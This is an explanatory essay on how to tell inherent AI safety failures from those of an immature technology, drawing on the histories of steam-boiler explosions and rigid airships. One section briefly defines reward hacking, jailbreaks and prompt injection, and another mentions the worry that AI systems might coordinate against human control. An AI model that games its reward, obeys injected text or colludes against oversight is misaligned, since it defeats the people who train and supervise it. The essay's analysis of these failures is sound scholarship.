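# Telling inherent safety failures from those of an immature technology in machine learning

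## What makes a safety failure inherent or a sign of immaturity

In machine learning, a program acquires its behaviour from examples and scores instead of following rules that somebody wrote out. Most current artificial intelligence (AI) uses machine learning, including the language models behind chatbots. These systems fail in ways that have persisted through several generations of models. For instance, they exploit flaws in the scores used to train them, and users find wordings that get them to help with things their developers meant to rule out. New technologies usually fail a lot at first, so failure alone is weak evidence of how safe a technology will eventually be.

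The distinction matters in practice because it determines how to respond. A failure that comes from immaturity calls for patience and repair, while an inherent one calls for another design, for containment (limiting the harm the failure does), or for not using the system at all. People who mistake a fixable failure for an inherent one abandon something useful, and those who make the opposite mistake keep deploying a system while they wait for a repair that will never arrive.

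An *immaturity-driven failure* is one that more knowledge, better practice or more effort can remove without changing the basic design. An *inherent failure* is one that no system in a stated class can avoid without losing what makes the class useful. The definition mentions usefulness because a failure can always be removed by making the system useless, as with a chatbot that gives no dangerous answers because it answers nothing. It mentions a class because a claim that a failure is inherent is incomplete until it says which systems it covers. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is a prominent defender of the view that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Yet in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he grants that anyone can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code, and calls such a program "in every sense fully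 controllable, explainable and safe". The ​unqualified claim that AI is inherently uncontrollable is therefore false, though it might still be true of some kinds of AI.

A claim that a failure is inherent also needs a reason. Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on the dangers of AI, who noticed that people use "impossible" both for a mathematical proof from stated axioms and for "I can't see any way to do that". Failing to see a way is weak evidence that none exists. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says one should infer "not much" about a problem's difficulty from a few failed attempts, since many such problems can be solved with ten years of work. In his experience, cleanly stated problems tend to be either soluble with moderate effort or provably impossible. He adds that a proof that no perfect,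 fully general method of making AI safe exists need not be very damning, because a method that works nearly all the time might still be possible. In that case, the quantity to watch is the *residual rate*, the failure rate that remains after every feasible repair, which can be very low even for an inherent failure.

### The level of a failure

The *level* of a failure is the widest class to which it belongs. An old story about tanks, which may be apocryphal, shows why the level matters. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) gives it as a frequently cited example. Developers wanted a computer vision system to recognise pictures of tanks, but it learned to distinguish the backgrounds instead. Suppose that every tank in the training photographs stood in woodland and every picture without a tank showed open field.

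The fault may be specific to this one model. If the photographer's pictures that week happened to be too similar, a more varied set would fix the problem without any other changes.

But if the fault returns with each new collection of photographs, attached to the season in one and the make of camera in another, it belongs to the training method. A procedure that rewards only agreement with the labels on a fixed set of photographs does not favor learning to recognize the tank over learning to recognize anything that happens to appear with it. A method that showed the same tank against hundreds of backgrounds might still fix this, but not if the problem lay in the architecture, the arrangement of calculations inside the system. An architecture that cannot represent an object apart from its surroundings would go wrong under any training method.

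An even wider class includes all systems trained on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Here the proxy is the share of photographs that the system labels correctly, but the designers want a detector that works in places nobody has photographed. Any system that developers select by the proxy can score perfectly and still fail to do what the designers want, whatever its architecture.

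The broadest class of failures affects every agent with limited knowledge. A human recruit who has seen tanks only in woods will make mistakes in a desert, and a good wooden decoy will fool almost anyone. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues from the "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently, so none can solve every problem. Such a failure is a poor objection to machine learning in particular, because a person doing the same job would be prone to it too.

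Two people can agree on all the facts about the tank detector and still disagree about whether its fault is inherent or a sign of immaturity, because one regards the training method as the basic design and the other regards it as a replaceable detail. Stating which level of the design the label refers to settles the dispute, or at least shows that it was about words.

### Brooks on essence and accident

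*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) drew a similar distinction for software. Using Aristotle's terms, it divided the difficulties of software into essence, those inherent in its nature, and accidents, those that accompany its production at a given time but are not inherent. Brooks counted four properties as essential. Software is complex, with few repeated parts and an enormous number of possible states. It has to conform to arbitrary human institutions and other people's interfaces. Users keep demanding changes. And it has no natural shape in space, so nobody can draw it the way an architect draws a building.

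Brooks argued that the great advances of the past had removed only accidental difficulties. High-level programming languages spared programmers the details of the machine. Time-sharing let many people use one computer at once and get quick replies, but nobody notices a further gain once a reply takes less than about a tenth of a second. If a fraction *e* of the work is essential, removing every accidental difficulty makes the work at most 1/*e* times faster. A tenfold gain would be possible only if accidental difficulties took up at least nine tenths of the effort, and Brooks did not believe they did.

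Much of this also applies to failures. A long record of improvement can come entirely from removing failures that were not inherent, in which case it is no evidence about the failures that remain. Brooks also points out that even a perfect mathematical proof of a program's correctness establishes only that the program meets its specification, and that the hardest part of the job is getting the specification right. Machine learning has a similar problem when a proxy differs from the goal behind it.

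Brooks's argument fits less well in other respects. He was writing mainly about the cost of building software, which people can pay. He expected disciplined effort to bring the tenfold improvement that no single invention would, whereas an inherent failure persists despite the effort. He also worked at only one level, software in general. And he had in mind programs that people wrote. He did want programmers to "grow" software by adding function after function to a running system, but a person still wrote each addition, whereas no one writes the functions of a trained neural network.

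Brooks's forecasts give reason for caution about the label "essential". He accepted that a program could be generated from a plain statement of the problem in a few special cases, such as sorting, but found it "hard even to imagine" how the technique could extend to ordinary software. Language models now routinely generate ordinary software this way. Deciding what a program should do is still hard, as he predicted, but his doubt about what machines could contribute reflected Yudkowsky's weaker kind of "impossible".

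### How failures end

The best outcome is to fix the failure without changing the design, as when better photographs fix the tank detector. Sometimes engineers remove the failure by changing the design, and it can be hard to tell which of the two has happened. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave an example in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*. He put the automatic detection of hate speech on Facebook at about 25 per cent five years earlier and at 95 per cent in the year before the interview, and credited large multilingual transformers, the architecture that language models use. This counts as a repair if the basic design is "a neural network that classifies posts", but as a replacement if it is the older network.

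Other failures persist, and people contain them. Containment can also fail, and its failure may be of a different kind from the one it is meant to catch. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) examines the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car did not identify a woman crossing outside a crosswalk. Everyone expected an experimental system to make such errors, so a human operator sat in the car to catch them, but the operator was looking at a phone. Managers had the means to check on operators afterwards and rarely did so, and US accident investigators named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause. Whatever the limits of machine vision, better practice could have prevented the lapse in supervision.

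Finally, people may abandon the technology, or one use of it. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent 62 million dollars over five years on a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson system. Raji and Dobbe recount that privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so Watson drew on official guidelines and journal articles instead. A new drug for tumours with a particular mutation changed the treatment of lung cancer on evidence that included only four lung cancer patients, and Watson could not adjust to so few cases. The project closed without any physician trusting it with actual patients. Watson did much better in genomics, where the data are structured and consistently recorded. The problem was a poor match between the method and the task of advising on cancer treatment, so it was enough to abandon that task.

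The outcome of a safety failure is imperfect evidence of whether it was inherent or a sign of immaturity. A successful repair shows that the failure came from immaturity. Abandonment of the technology is much weaker evidence that the failure was inherent, since funding can run out or a rival can win before anyone has tried hard to fix the failure. People may also keep containing a failure only because that costs less than fixing it.

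### How developers train a model

A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer gives the network a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the computer adjusts the parameters to make the actual next word more probable. Repeating this over a vast body of text produces a model that writes fluently and has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, along with errors and dangerous material from the same text.

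In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, a system acts and receives a score, and an algorithm works backwards to decide which steps deserve the credit. In chess, as LeCun and Manyika discuss, the score may come only when the game is over. For language models, the score often comes from people who rate the outputs, but a computer can check an output that is a program or a mathematical proof. Both kinds of score are proxies for what the developers want.

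Safety training applies these methods to conduct. Developers train the model to imitate good answers to dangerous requests, usually refusals, and then reward it for refusing such requests and for answering harmless ones. This produces a tendency spread across the parameters, with no separate rule that someone could read and check. LeCun points out that developers can cover the common questions, but a long tail of others always lies outside the training set. He was speaking of knowledge and common sense, but the same worry applies to refusals. Newer models handle much rarer questions, but it is still unclear whether training can ever eliminate the failures.

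Four kinds of failure recur in systems trained in these ways. *Reward hacking* is scoring well on the proxy through behaviour that does not serve the intended goal, like the simulated footballer that repeatedly touched the ball to collect credit for possession. A *jailbreak* is a user's input that makes a model give help it was trained to refuse. *Prompt injection* is text from a third party that a model treats as an instruction, such as a line in a web page that the user supplied as material to work on. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a learned system get it wrong.

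### Two expectations

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker cite picked locks, prison escapes, forged signatures and broken cryptographic protocols, and conclude that every safety or security measure people have devised has eventually failed. From a list of AI failures since 1959 they draw a rule: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." In ordinary computer security such failures are bearable because the defender gets another chance. A superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, might not allow one, so safety there would require that no attack or error ever gets through. They also point out that millennia of law, education, religion and punishment have not made human beings safe. Yampolskiy has since made the stronger claim that safety failure is inherent in superintelligence as a class. SciTechDaily quotes him as saying that nobody will find a safe design for it because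 "no such design is possible".

Taken literally, the rule about X is too broad, since the same 2016 paper notes that computers learned to play perfect checkers in 2007. The word "eventually" also covers very rare failures. If a system fails with probability *r* on each use, independently of the others, its chance of surviving *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero for any *r* above zero. Commercial aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, according to Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). At that rate, the chance of at least one fatal accident is about 63 per cent in 16 million flights and close to 100 per cent in 100 million. Aviation therefore fits Yampolskiy's rule, yet flying is still sensible. His argument depends mostly on the premise that a single failure could be final, which concerns the stakes of a failure and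 not its source. His comparison with lock-picking does give him a good reply. The calculation assumes that failures happen by chance, but a lock-picker looks for them deliberately. An attacker who finds one input that works can use it repeatedly, and the average rate then means very little.

Others expect ordinary engineering to make AI safe. Christiano told AI Impacts that a common view in machine learning is that researchers will try many things, run into problems, and probably solve them. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote in 2021, in a comment quoted in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, that adopting the safety practices of other engineering professions would be enough. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes LeCun as expecting AI to become safe through iterative refinement, as cars and aircraft did. This view assumes that defences built up step by step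 will keep ahead of the threat, and that if they do not, clear warning signs will come before it is too late. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan openly accepts these assumptions in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, where he faced the objection that powerful AI systems might coordinate against human control, so people could not rely on some of them to keep the others in check.

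The two camps disagree less about current systems than this suggests. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun says he wants AI that is safe by design, "not by fine-tuning", which is how he characterises language models. He told TIME that he would hard-wire objectives into a new kind of system so that it could not produce an output that broke its guardrails. So he also believes in an inherent flaw, but he attributes it to one architecture, while Yampolskiy attributes it to every possible superintelligence.

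A fixable failure can still do damage before it is fixed. Aviation took decades to reach its present accident rate, and Windows on Theory doubts that institutions can adapt to AI as fast as the technology moves. When LeCun compared AI to airliners, TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died during the trial and error that led to today's safety.

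## Steam boilers and the end of their explosions

Explosions of high-pressure steam boilers killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century, but these boilers almost never explode today. Engineers fixed the problem without abandoning the boilers, though it took well over a hundred years.

### Watt and high-pressure steam

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam. James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton, the leading British engine makers of the late eighteenth century, used steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi). Much of their engines' force came from condensing the steam, which left a partial vacuum for the atmosphere to push into. Higher pressure would have given more power at lower cost. Watt opposed it because he thought the risk of explosion was unacceptable, and his patent helped him keep competitors from building such engines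 until it expired in 1800.

Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States soon built engines without a condenser, in which the steam pushed the piston directly. According to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, eighteenth-century boilers had rarely worked above 10 psi and seldom exploded, whereas Trevithick and others went above 30. Bernhardt's *The Practical Engineers’ Rebellion* (2008) explains that the new engine suited the Mississippi and the other western rivers of the United States, where steamboats needed power to handle swift currents and light machinery to travel in shallow water. Their boilers began at 50 to 125 psi and passed 200 by the mid-1850s.

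The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist, quotes these figures in a paper from the early 1990s, which the IEEE's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted in 2021. Historians' counts of the deaths over about the same period range from 2,221 to 3,270.

### Why boilers burst

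Steam pushes outward on a boiler and stretches its metal. In a cylinder of radius *r* and wall thickness *t*, a pressure *p* puts the wall under a tension of about *pr*/*t*. A typical western steamboat boiler was 42 inches across and made of quarter-inch iron, so a steam pressure of 10 psi produced a tension of 840 psi, and 150 psi produced 12,600 psi. The boiler burst when the tension exceeded the strength of the metal at its weakest place, either because the pressure rose or because the metal deteriorated.

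In *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, Edward Marten, the chief engineer of a British boiler insurer, listed 1,046 explosions and assigned a cause to 649 of them. Wear and corrosion accounted for 145, excessive pressure for 137, faulty construction or neglected repairs for 125, and the collapse of internal tubes for 119. In another 114 the metal had overheated, usually because the water was low or a crust of scale kept it off the plates. The remaining 9 had outside causes such as lightning. Marten warned that many of these attributions were probably wrong, but if they are roughly right, no single remedy could have prevented a quarter of these 649 explosions.

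The violence of a boiler explosion came mostly from the water. Only pressure keeps the water in a working boiler liquid, since it is far above its normal boiling point. When the boiler first tears, the pressure drops, and much of the water turns to steam at once and rips the boiler apart. According to Bernhardt, a cubic foot of boiling water at 60 to 70 psi holds about as much energy as a pound of gunpowder. The destruction was so great that many people thought ordinary steam pressure could not explain it.

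Engineers added safety valves, which opened at a set pressure, and fusible plugs, made of a soft metal alloy that melted when the boiler got too hot. Explosions still kept increasing. A valve could not protect a boiler too corroded to bear its ordinary working pressure, and Marten thought this was far more common than a large rise in pressure. Steam could also cause a hidden defect in the plugs by squeezing some of the metals out of the alloy, so that what remained no longer melted at the intended temperature.

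Operators also overrode the safety devices. British boiler-minders put bricks on the safety valves to get more pressure. Bernhardt argues that engineers on the western rivers had a serious reason to do something similar. A boat that ran short of power in a strong current could hit the rocks or another vessel, and such collisions had drowned many more passengers than explosions had killed. Leveson faults the designers for assuming that owners and operators would behave rationally and conscientiously, but some operators were acting rationally to avoid collisions.

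Steamboats usually exploded at or near a landing. The main engine drove the pumps that fed water to the boilers, so the pumps stopped when the boat did, while the fire kept burning. The water normally stood only about an inch above the hot internal tubes, compared with some 14 inches in a locomotive, so the tubes were soon exposed. Rivermen knew that explosions were linked to low water in the boilers, but not why. A separately driven pump, which came into wide use shortly before 1852, helped by keeping the boilers full while the boat was docked.

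### The Franklin Institute's experiments

In 1830 an explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* at Memphis killed about 60 people. The Secretary of the Treasury then funded experiments by the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, this was the first time the federal government had paid for private research. The investigators built a small glass boiler so they could watch the water, and a larger iron one, and fitted both with thermometers and gauges.

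According to one popular theory, water touching red-hot iron broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. The investigators found that this did not happen inside a boiler. According to another, cold water pumped into an overheated boiler flashed into steam and caused a surge of pressure. In the experiments the pressure fell instead, and the more water they injected, the further it fell. Western boatmen believed that only a sudden rise in pressure could make a boiler explode, but when the investigators took test boilers to an abandoned quarry and raised the pressure slowly, the boilers still exploded. A second team measured how the strength of iron and copper changed with heat.

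These results left in place the ordinary explanation that a boiler exploded when the steam pressure was too high for the metal. Builders could act on this explanation, unlike the theory of exploding gas, by using better iron, testing it, and keeping it covered with water. But the Institute's report, finished in 1836, was printed separately in only 500 copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it until the Patent Office issued long extracts in 10,000 copies in 1849. In 1866 a jury in Leicester still blamed decomposed steam for an explosion that Marten traced to a shell weakened by its manhole.

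### Laws, inspectors and insurers

Congress passed its first boiler law in 1838, after the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. The law required inspections twice a year but gave the inspectors no criteria, and their only pay was a five-dollar fee from the owner of each boat. A much stricter law in 1852 required inspectors to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working pressure. Water barely compresses, so a boiler that fails this test leaks or tears without exploding. The 1852 law also required licences for engineers, an adequate water supply, iron stamped with its quality, and a safety valve in a locked case.

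Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, tested whether the laws worked. They measured explosions on the western rivers per mile travelled by each passenger or crew member. Their yearly figures average about 44 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825–29, 9 in 1847–51, and 2.3 in 1853–60. Most of the improvement therefore came before effective regulation, and they attribute it to many small advances in machinery and management. They found no effect of the 1838 law, but the 1852 law does seem to have reduced explosions. From the earlier trend they would have expected a rate of 9.5 in 1853, and the actual rate was 2.2. Some of that drop may be due to the new pumps, glass water gauges and stronger boiler ends that spread at about the same time.

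Engineers kept exceeding the pressure limit. Bernhardt gives the limit as 150 psi (Langlois and colleagues say 110) and reports that boats usually ran at 175 to 200. By his figure, a boiler certified for 150 had already withstood 225 in the test, so the law gave passengers some protection even when their engineer ignored it. The Treasury's favourite device, a fusible-alloy alarm called the Evans safety guard, depended much more on engineers' cooperation. Hundreds of boats carried it by 1855, but engineers thought it a nuisance that took away control of their own machinery, and their resistance had ended its use by the early 1860s.

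Even with inspections, a bad repair could still lead to an explosion. In 1865, workmen hurriedly repaired a boiler on the steamboat *Sultana* by riveting a thinner plate over a hole. Soon afterward the boat, badly overloaded with released prisoners of war, exploded on the Mississippi, probably killing more than 1,500 people (Thomson, *Learning from Ignorance*, 2013).

The 1852 law did not cover boilers on land. Insurers were the first to inspect these systematically, beginning in 1866 with the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which insured a boiler only if its own inspectors had examined it. This gave owners a financial reason to maintain their boilers, but the insurance was voluntary. The company recorded 170 explosions and 259 deaths in the United States in 1880, figures that Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* printed the next year.

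In March 1905 an old backup boiler shot up through a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The explosion and fire killed 58 people. An inspector had examined the boiler three months earlier, and the inquiry blamed a "hidden defect". After a second factory explosion in 1906, Massachusetts adopted strict rules, and in 1914 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) issued a general boiler code. It defined a maximum allowable working pressure and set minimums for the distance between rows of rivets and the capacity of relief valves. Most of the United States and Canada later made it law.

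By about 1970 the American rate of explosions was close to zero. Over the same period pressures had risen from at most about 10 atmospheres to around 160 in power stations. Boilers had become safer while doing far more work, so these explosions were not inherent to useful boilers.

Britain took a different route. Its land boilers became more dangerous for decades, with 104 recorded explosions in the 1840s, 248 in the 1850s and 483 in the 1860s. Between about 1840 and 1869, deaths grew faster than the horsepower of stationary engines. One factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers with four storeys of workers above them. Bartrip shows that the state never set up regular inspection of land boilers, although Leveson writes that Britain eventually enforced high standards. Private associations and insurers inspected the boilers instead. The *Boiler Explosions Act 1882*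 required every explosion to be reported within 24 hours. The Board of Trade could then send engineers to find the cause, and it had to publish their findings. Before the Act, the only inquiry was a coroner's inquest, held only when somebody had died, and the jury almost always returned a verdict of accidental death.

### Fourteen deaths and 383

In 1905, according to Leveson, boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States. The comparison is rough because the United States had about twice as many people and probably more boilers, and because the Brockton disaster happened that year. But even without Brockton, the American figure is 23 times the British one, and Americans are unlikely to have run 23 times as many boilers.

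The physics was the same in both countries and the riveted boilers were broadly the same, so if frequent explosions had been inherent in the design, Britain would have had them too. The difference must lie mostly in how people built, inspected and ran the boilers. *A Safety Locomotive Boiler*, from Railway Wonders of the World, gives the same explanation for why locomotives often blew up in America but very rarely in Britain. The British figure shows how safe riveted boilers could be with the knowledge of 1905, nine years before the ASME code and long before welding replaced rivets. It does not show that anyone could have prevented the last 14 deaths. If there had been no gap between the countries, explosions might still have been preventable, because both countries could have been equally careless.

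### Watt's judgement, and an observer's in 1840

Watt was right that high-pressure steam would kill many people, but it is less clear how much more dangerous it was than low-pressure steam. Langlois and colleagues point out that up to 1832 low-pressure boilers, mostly on eastern boats, had injured more Americans than high-pressure ones. Watt's doubts seem to have been about the metal and workmanship of his own day, which could improve. If he thought the danger was permanent, he was wrong. He also made his living from low-pressure engines. Trevithick, who had his own engine to sell, complained that Boulton and Watt were doing their utmost to spread false accounts of an explosion in newspapers and private letters. Watt's commercial interest doesn't make his warning false, but it is a reason to judge the warning by the arguments for it.

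In 1840, the statistics would have misled anyone wondering whether boilers would ever be safe. The figures of Langlois and colleagues imply that explosions on the western rivers rose from 4 in 1825 to 16 in 1850 because traffic grew so fast, even though the risk per mile fell by about seven eighths. Newspapers reported the explosions, but nobody published good estimates of the miles travelled until the 1970s. Explosions also became rarer in the two years after the 1838 law, and an observer would naturally have credited the law, probably wrongly. An observer in Britain would have seen no improvement for another generation.

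The evidence about causes was much better. The Franklin Institute had ruled out the more mysterious theories by 1836, and the steamboat agent William Redfield was already calling for stronger boilers and qualified engineers. The ordinary explanation set no limit on how safe a boiler could be, since people could control every quantity in *pr*/*t* and test the strength of the metal. It would have been reasonable to conclude in 1840 that explosions were fixable. That evidence could not show how long the fix would take, because that depended on when owners would pay for it or governments would make them.

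### Leveson's comparison with software

Leveson retold this history as a warning about computers that control dangerous machinery. She thought software engineering was lagging behind computer hardware, as boilers had lagged behind engines. She also thought programmers, like the makers of the early safety devices, were relying on methods nobody had properly tested. One of her examples is N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer takes the majority answer. The idea comes from hardware, where duplicate parts fail at random and so seldom fail together. Several experiments cast doubt on whether separately written programs fail independently.

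The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine whose designers replaced the usual hardware safety interlocks with software. It gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and the company eventually added hardware safety devices. Leveson wanted engineers to use simple designs, independent backups and experiments to find out which methods work, rather than follow Watt in campaigning against new technology. She approved of a Canadian reactor shutdown program of about 6,000 lines, which was short enough for engineers to verify, but worried about a British system with 100,000.

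Two differences weaken the comparison between boilers and software. Boiler makers could make a boiler safer with thicker plate, which lowers the tension throughout the shell, and software has no obvious equivalent. Boiler makers also learned from thousands of explosions, whereas Leveson herself notes that computers control some systems in which even a few accidents could be disastrous.

Machine learning also differs from boilers in that its weak points can be actively sought out. People who attack a language model look for new flaws once the old ones are fixed, and training by reward can drive a system towards whatever flaws its score contains. Strengthening a bad seam in a boiler does not set off a search for another. The closest parallel in boiler history is the engineer who wanted more power and worked around any device that stood in the way. Valves and plugs did badly against such engineers,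 while the pressure test and the separate pump did better because they depended less on the engineers' cooperation.

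## Rigid airships and why they were abandoned

A rigid airship had a metal skeleton under a fabric cover and a row of gasbags inside for lift. In the 1920s it seemed likely to become the main means of long-distance air travel. Davison (2015), in *The R.101 story*, notes that aeroplanes then had a range of 300 to 500 miles and very unreliable engines, while more than a hundred people had already crossed the Atlantic by rigid airship. A series of disasters followed, and no passenger service has used large rigid airships since 1937. Boilers killed far more people, yet engineers kept them and made them safe. The early losses were a correct sign that airships would be abandoned, but that does not settle whether the danger was inherent.

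Airships faced two separate hazards. Most used hydrogen, which burns. They also had very large, light hulls, which storms could break or drive into the ground. Using helium removed the hydrogen hazard but did almost nothing to protect the hulls from storms.

### Hydrogen fires

The German passenger airship *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing at Lakehurst, New Jersey, on 6 May 1937, and burned up in 32 seconds, according to *The Hindenburg Disaster*. Smithsonian Magazine puts the deaths at 35 of the 97 people aboard and one on the ground. *A Comparative Digest of the Investigations and Findings* (Knight, 1938) compares the American and German inquiries. Both concluded that hydrogen had probably leaked near the stern and mixed with air, and that an electrical discharge had lit it. The Americans favoured a faint discharge from the hull into the charged air, and the Germans a spark between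 the wet cover and the metal frame. Neither could prove its explanation, and the Germans did not entirely rule out sabotage, but helium would not have burned in any of these cases.

The British airship R101 is a more complicated case. It crashed near Beauvais in France on 5 October 1930, on its way to India, killing 48 of the 54 people aboard. According to The Spectator's *The R101 Report* (1931), the court of inquiry blamed a sudden loss of gas from the forward bags combined with a heavy down-current of air. Lawton (2018), in *Control response and crash of HMA R101*, argues that the second, fatal dive began when an elevator cable broke. The court knew about the broken cable but thought the fire after the crash had broken it.

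R.101 hit the ground fairly gently. One survivor described the impact as a "crunch", according to The National Archives' *Extract from the Report of the R.101 Inquiry*, and Davison judges that people on the accommodation decks could have survived it if there had been no fire. Using helium instead of hydrogen would probably have saved most of them, though it would not have kept the ship in the air.

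Britain and Germany used hydrogen largely because the United States had a near-monopoly on helium. This was a supply problem, and the American navy flew airships of the same basic design on helium.

### What a cubic metre of gas can lift

The lift of a gas is the weight of the air it displaces minus its own weight. At sea level and 15 °C, a cubic metre of air weighs about 1.23 kg, hydrogen 0.09 kg and helium 0.17 kg, so hydrogen lifts about 1.14 kg per cubic metre and helium 1.06 kg. Real airships got slightly less lift. The figures in *Cause of the Loss of R.101* (1931) work out to 1.09 kg per cubic metre for R101 in its final form, and those in Naval History and Heritage Command's *Akron (ZRS-4)* work out to about 1.0 kg for the American *Akron*.

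Helium provides only about 7 per cent less total lift than hydrogen. But the frame and engines weigh the same with either gas, so the whole loss comes out of the lift available for fuel, crew and passengers. R101 in its final form could lift 167 tons with hydrogen, and the ship's fixed weight was 118 tons. With helium, it would have lost about 12 of the remaining 49 tons. That is a serious loss, but a ship designed for helium could bear it. The helium-filled *Akron* had about 45 per cent of its lift left for its load.

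The second hazard, wind, follows from the same arithmetic. Each cubic metre of gas lifts about one kilogram, which has to cover everything in the airship, including the structure that resists the wind. A cubic metre of displaced water supports about a thousand kilograms, which is why a seagoing ship can have a steel hull. To lift some 180 tonnes, the *Akron* needed a hull 785 feet long, all of it exposed to the wind.

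Making the ship bigger does not solve this. If every dimension of the hull grows in proportion to a length *L*, lift grows with volume, as *L*³. The force of a given gust grows with the area it strikes, as *L*², but it acts over a longer hull, so its bending effect grows as *L*³. The lengthwise girders are also farther apart and resist bending with more leverage, so their cross-section need only grow as *L*². Because they are also longer, their weight grows as *L*³, as fast as the lift. By this rough estimate, a bigger airship carries more but is no better at withstanding a gust, unless its designers use a larger share of the lift for structure. An airship designer who wanted thicker girders therefore had to give up fuel or passengers, whereas the owner of a factory boiler could strengthen it just by paying for thicker plate.

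R101's designers ran into this problem. An earlier British airship, R38, broke up during a deliberate sharp turn in 1921, killing 44 people, according to the US Congress's Joint Committee to Investigate Dirigible Disasters (1934). British regulators then set a much higher standard of hull strength. In a letter of January 1930 that Davison reproduces, R101's chief designer, Vincent Richmond, wrote that nobody could have foreseen how much weight this would add. The specification called for 60 tons of useful lift, but the ship as first built had 35. The heavy engines were partly to blame, but Richmond did not think better engines would be enough. He concluded that an airship of five million cubic feet was "not suitable (inherently)" for carrying 100 passengers on 2,500-mile journeys to the East at all times of the year. Such a service would need larger ships or more stops.

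The engineers stripped out fittings, inserted an extra bay with another gasbag, and loosened the wiring around the other bags so that they could expand. This raised the useful lift to 49 tons. But looser bags could rub against the frame, which may have helped cause the crash. Philip Teed, who had worked with both of Britain's airship teams, suspected that rows of small chafed holes had suddenly joined up. That is only one theory, but it shows how a shortage of lift could become a safety problem.

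### The American ships

The US Navy operated four large rigid airships, all filled with helium, and lost three of them in storms.

The *Shenandoah* broke up over Ohio on 3 September 1925. Fourteen of the crew died and 29 survived, some by flying the severed bow to the ground as a free balloon, according to the Naval Historical Center. A naval court mainly blamed the force of the air currents, as reported in Papers Past's *Loss of Shenandoah*, and found that the ship represented the best practice of its time, according to Time. The captain had removed 10 of the 18 automatic gas valves to save helium, and *Crash of U.S. Navy Dirigible "Shenandoah"* sets out the rival theory that the gas cells over-expanded as the ship rose. If so, the use of helium to prevent fire contributed to the break-up, which a cheaper supply might have prevented.

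The *Akron* crashed off New Jersey on 4 April 1933, and 73 of the 76 people aboard died (the congressional committee counted one more). Its hull was probably intact until the tail hit the sea. A former commander of the ship reconstructed the last minutes in the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Loss of the Akron* (1934). A down-current pushed the ship towards the water, and the crew raised the nose to climb. At 30 degrees, the stern of a 785-foot ship is nearly 400 feet lower than the bow. The ship was also lower than the crew thought, because their altimeter worked by air pressure, which falls near the centre of a storm. It showed 1,600 feet before the final descent, when the true height may have been only 1,000.

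Much of this was fixable. Engineers could build a better altimeter, and forecasters could issue more than two full weather maps a day. The committee also found that the life belts required by navy regulations were in a storeroom at Lakehurst. The length of the hull was not fixable in the same way, because it followed from the weight the ship had to lift.

The committee blamed the ship's navigation, but it also saw no prospect of building a useful airship that could resist the strongest vertical currents, so crews would have to avoid them. This stops just short of calling the weakness inherent, because the claim covers only useful airships. It counts against airships less than it might seem to, since aeroplanes also had to avoid bad storms. The *Akron*'s former commander mentions that Lindbergh had recently landed in a desert to escape one. Avoiding storms was harder for airships because they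 were bigger and slower. The *Akron* cruised at about 50 knots, and the storm centre was moving at up to 43.

The *Macon*, the *Akron*'s sister ship, came down off California on 12 February 1935 after a gust tore off its upper fin and gas escaped. Two of the 83 people aboard died, according to HistoryNet's *The Airship USS Macon Crashes*. The crash may be weak evidence that rigid airships were inherently unsafe, even though it looks like the clearest case of a hull too weak for the weather. ZRS The Movie's *USS Macon*, an enthusiasts' account, reports that wind-tunnel tests had already shown that the heaviest loads on the fins fell away from the structure's strong points, and that a naval officer vetoed the reinforcing cable the builder proposed. If that account is right, the *Macon* needed a modest repair and could have carried the extra weight.

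### The Zeppelin record

The best evidence that airships could be safe is the German *Graf Zeppelin*. Between 1928 and 1937 it made 590 flights and covered more than a million miles, using hydrogen for lift, without a passenger death. It flew for about 17,000 hours, ten times as many as the *Akron*. The committee also noted in 1933 that no passenger had ever died on any German commercial Zeppelin, and in 1936 the *Hindenburg* crossed the ocean 34 times without an accident.

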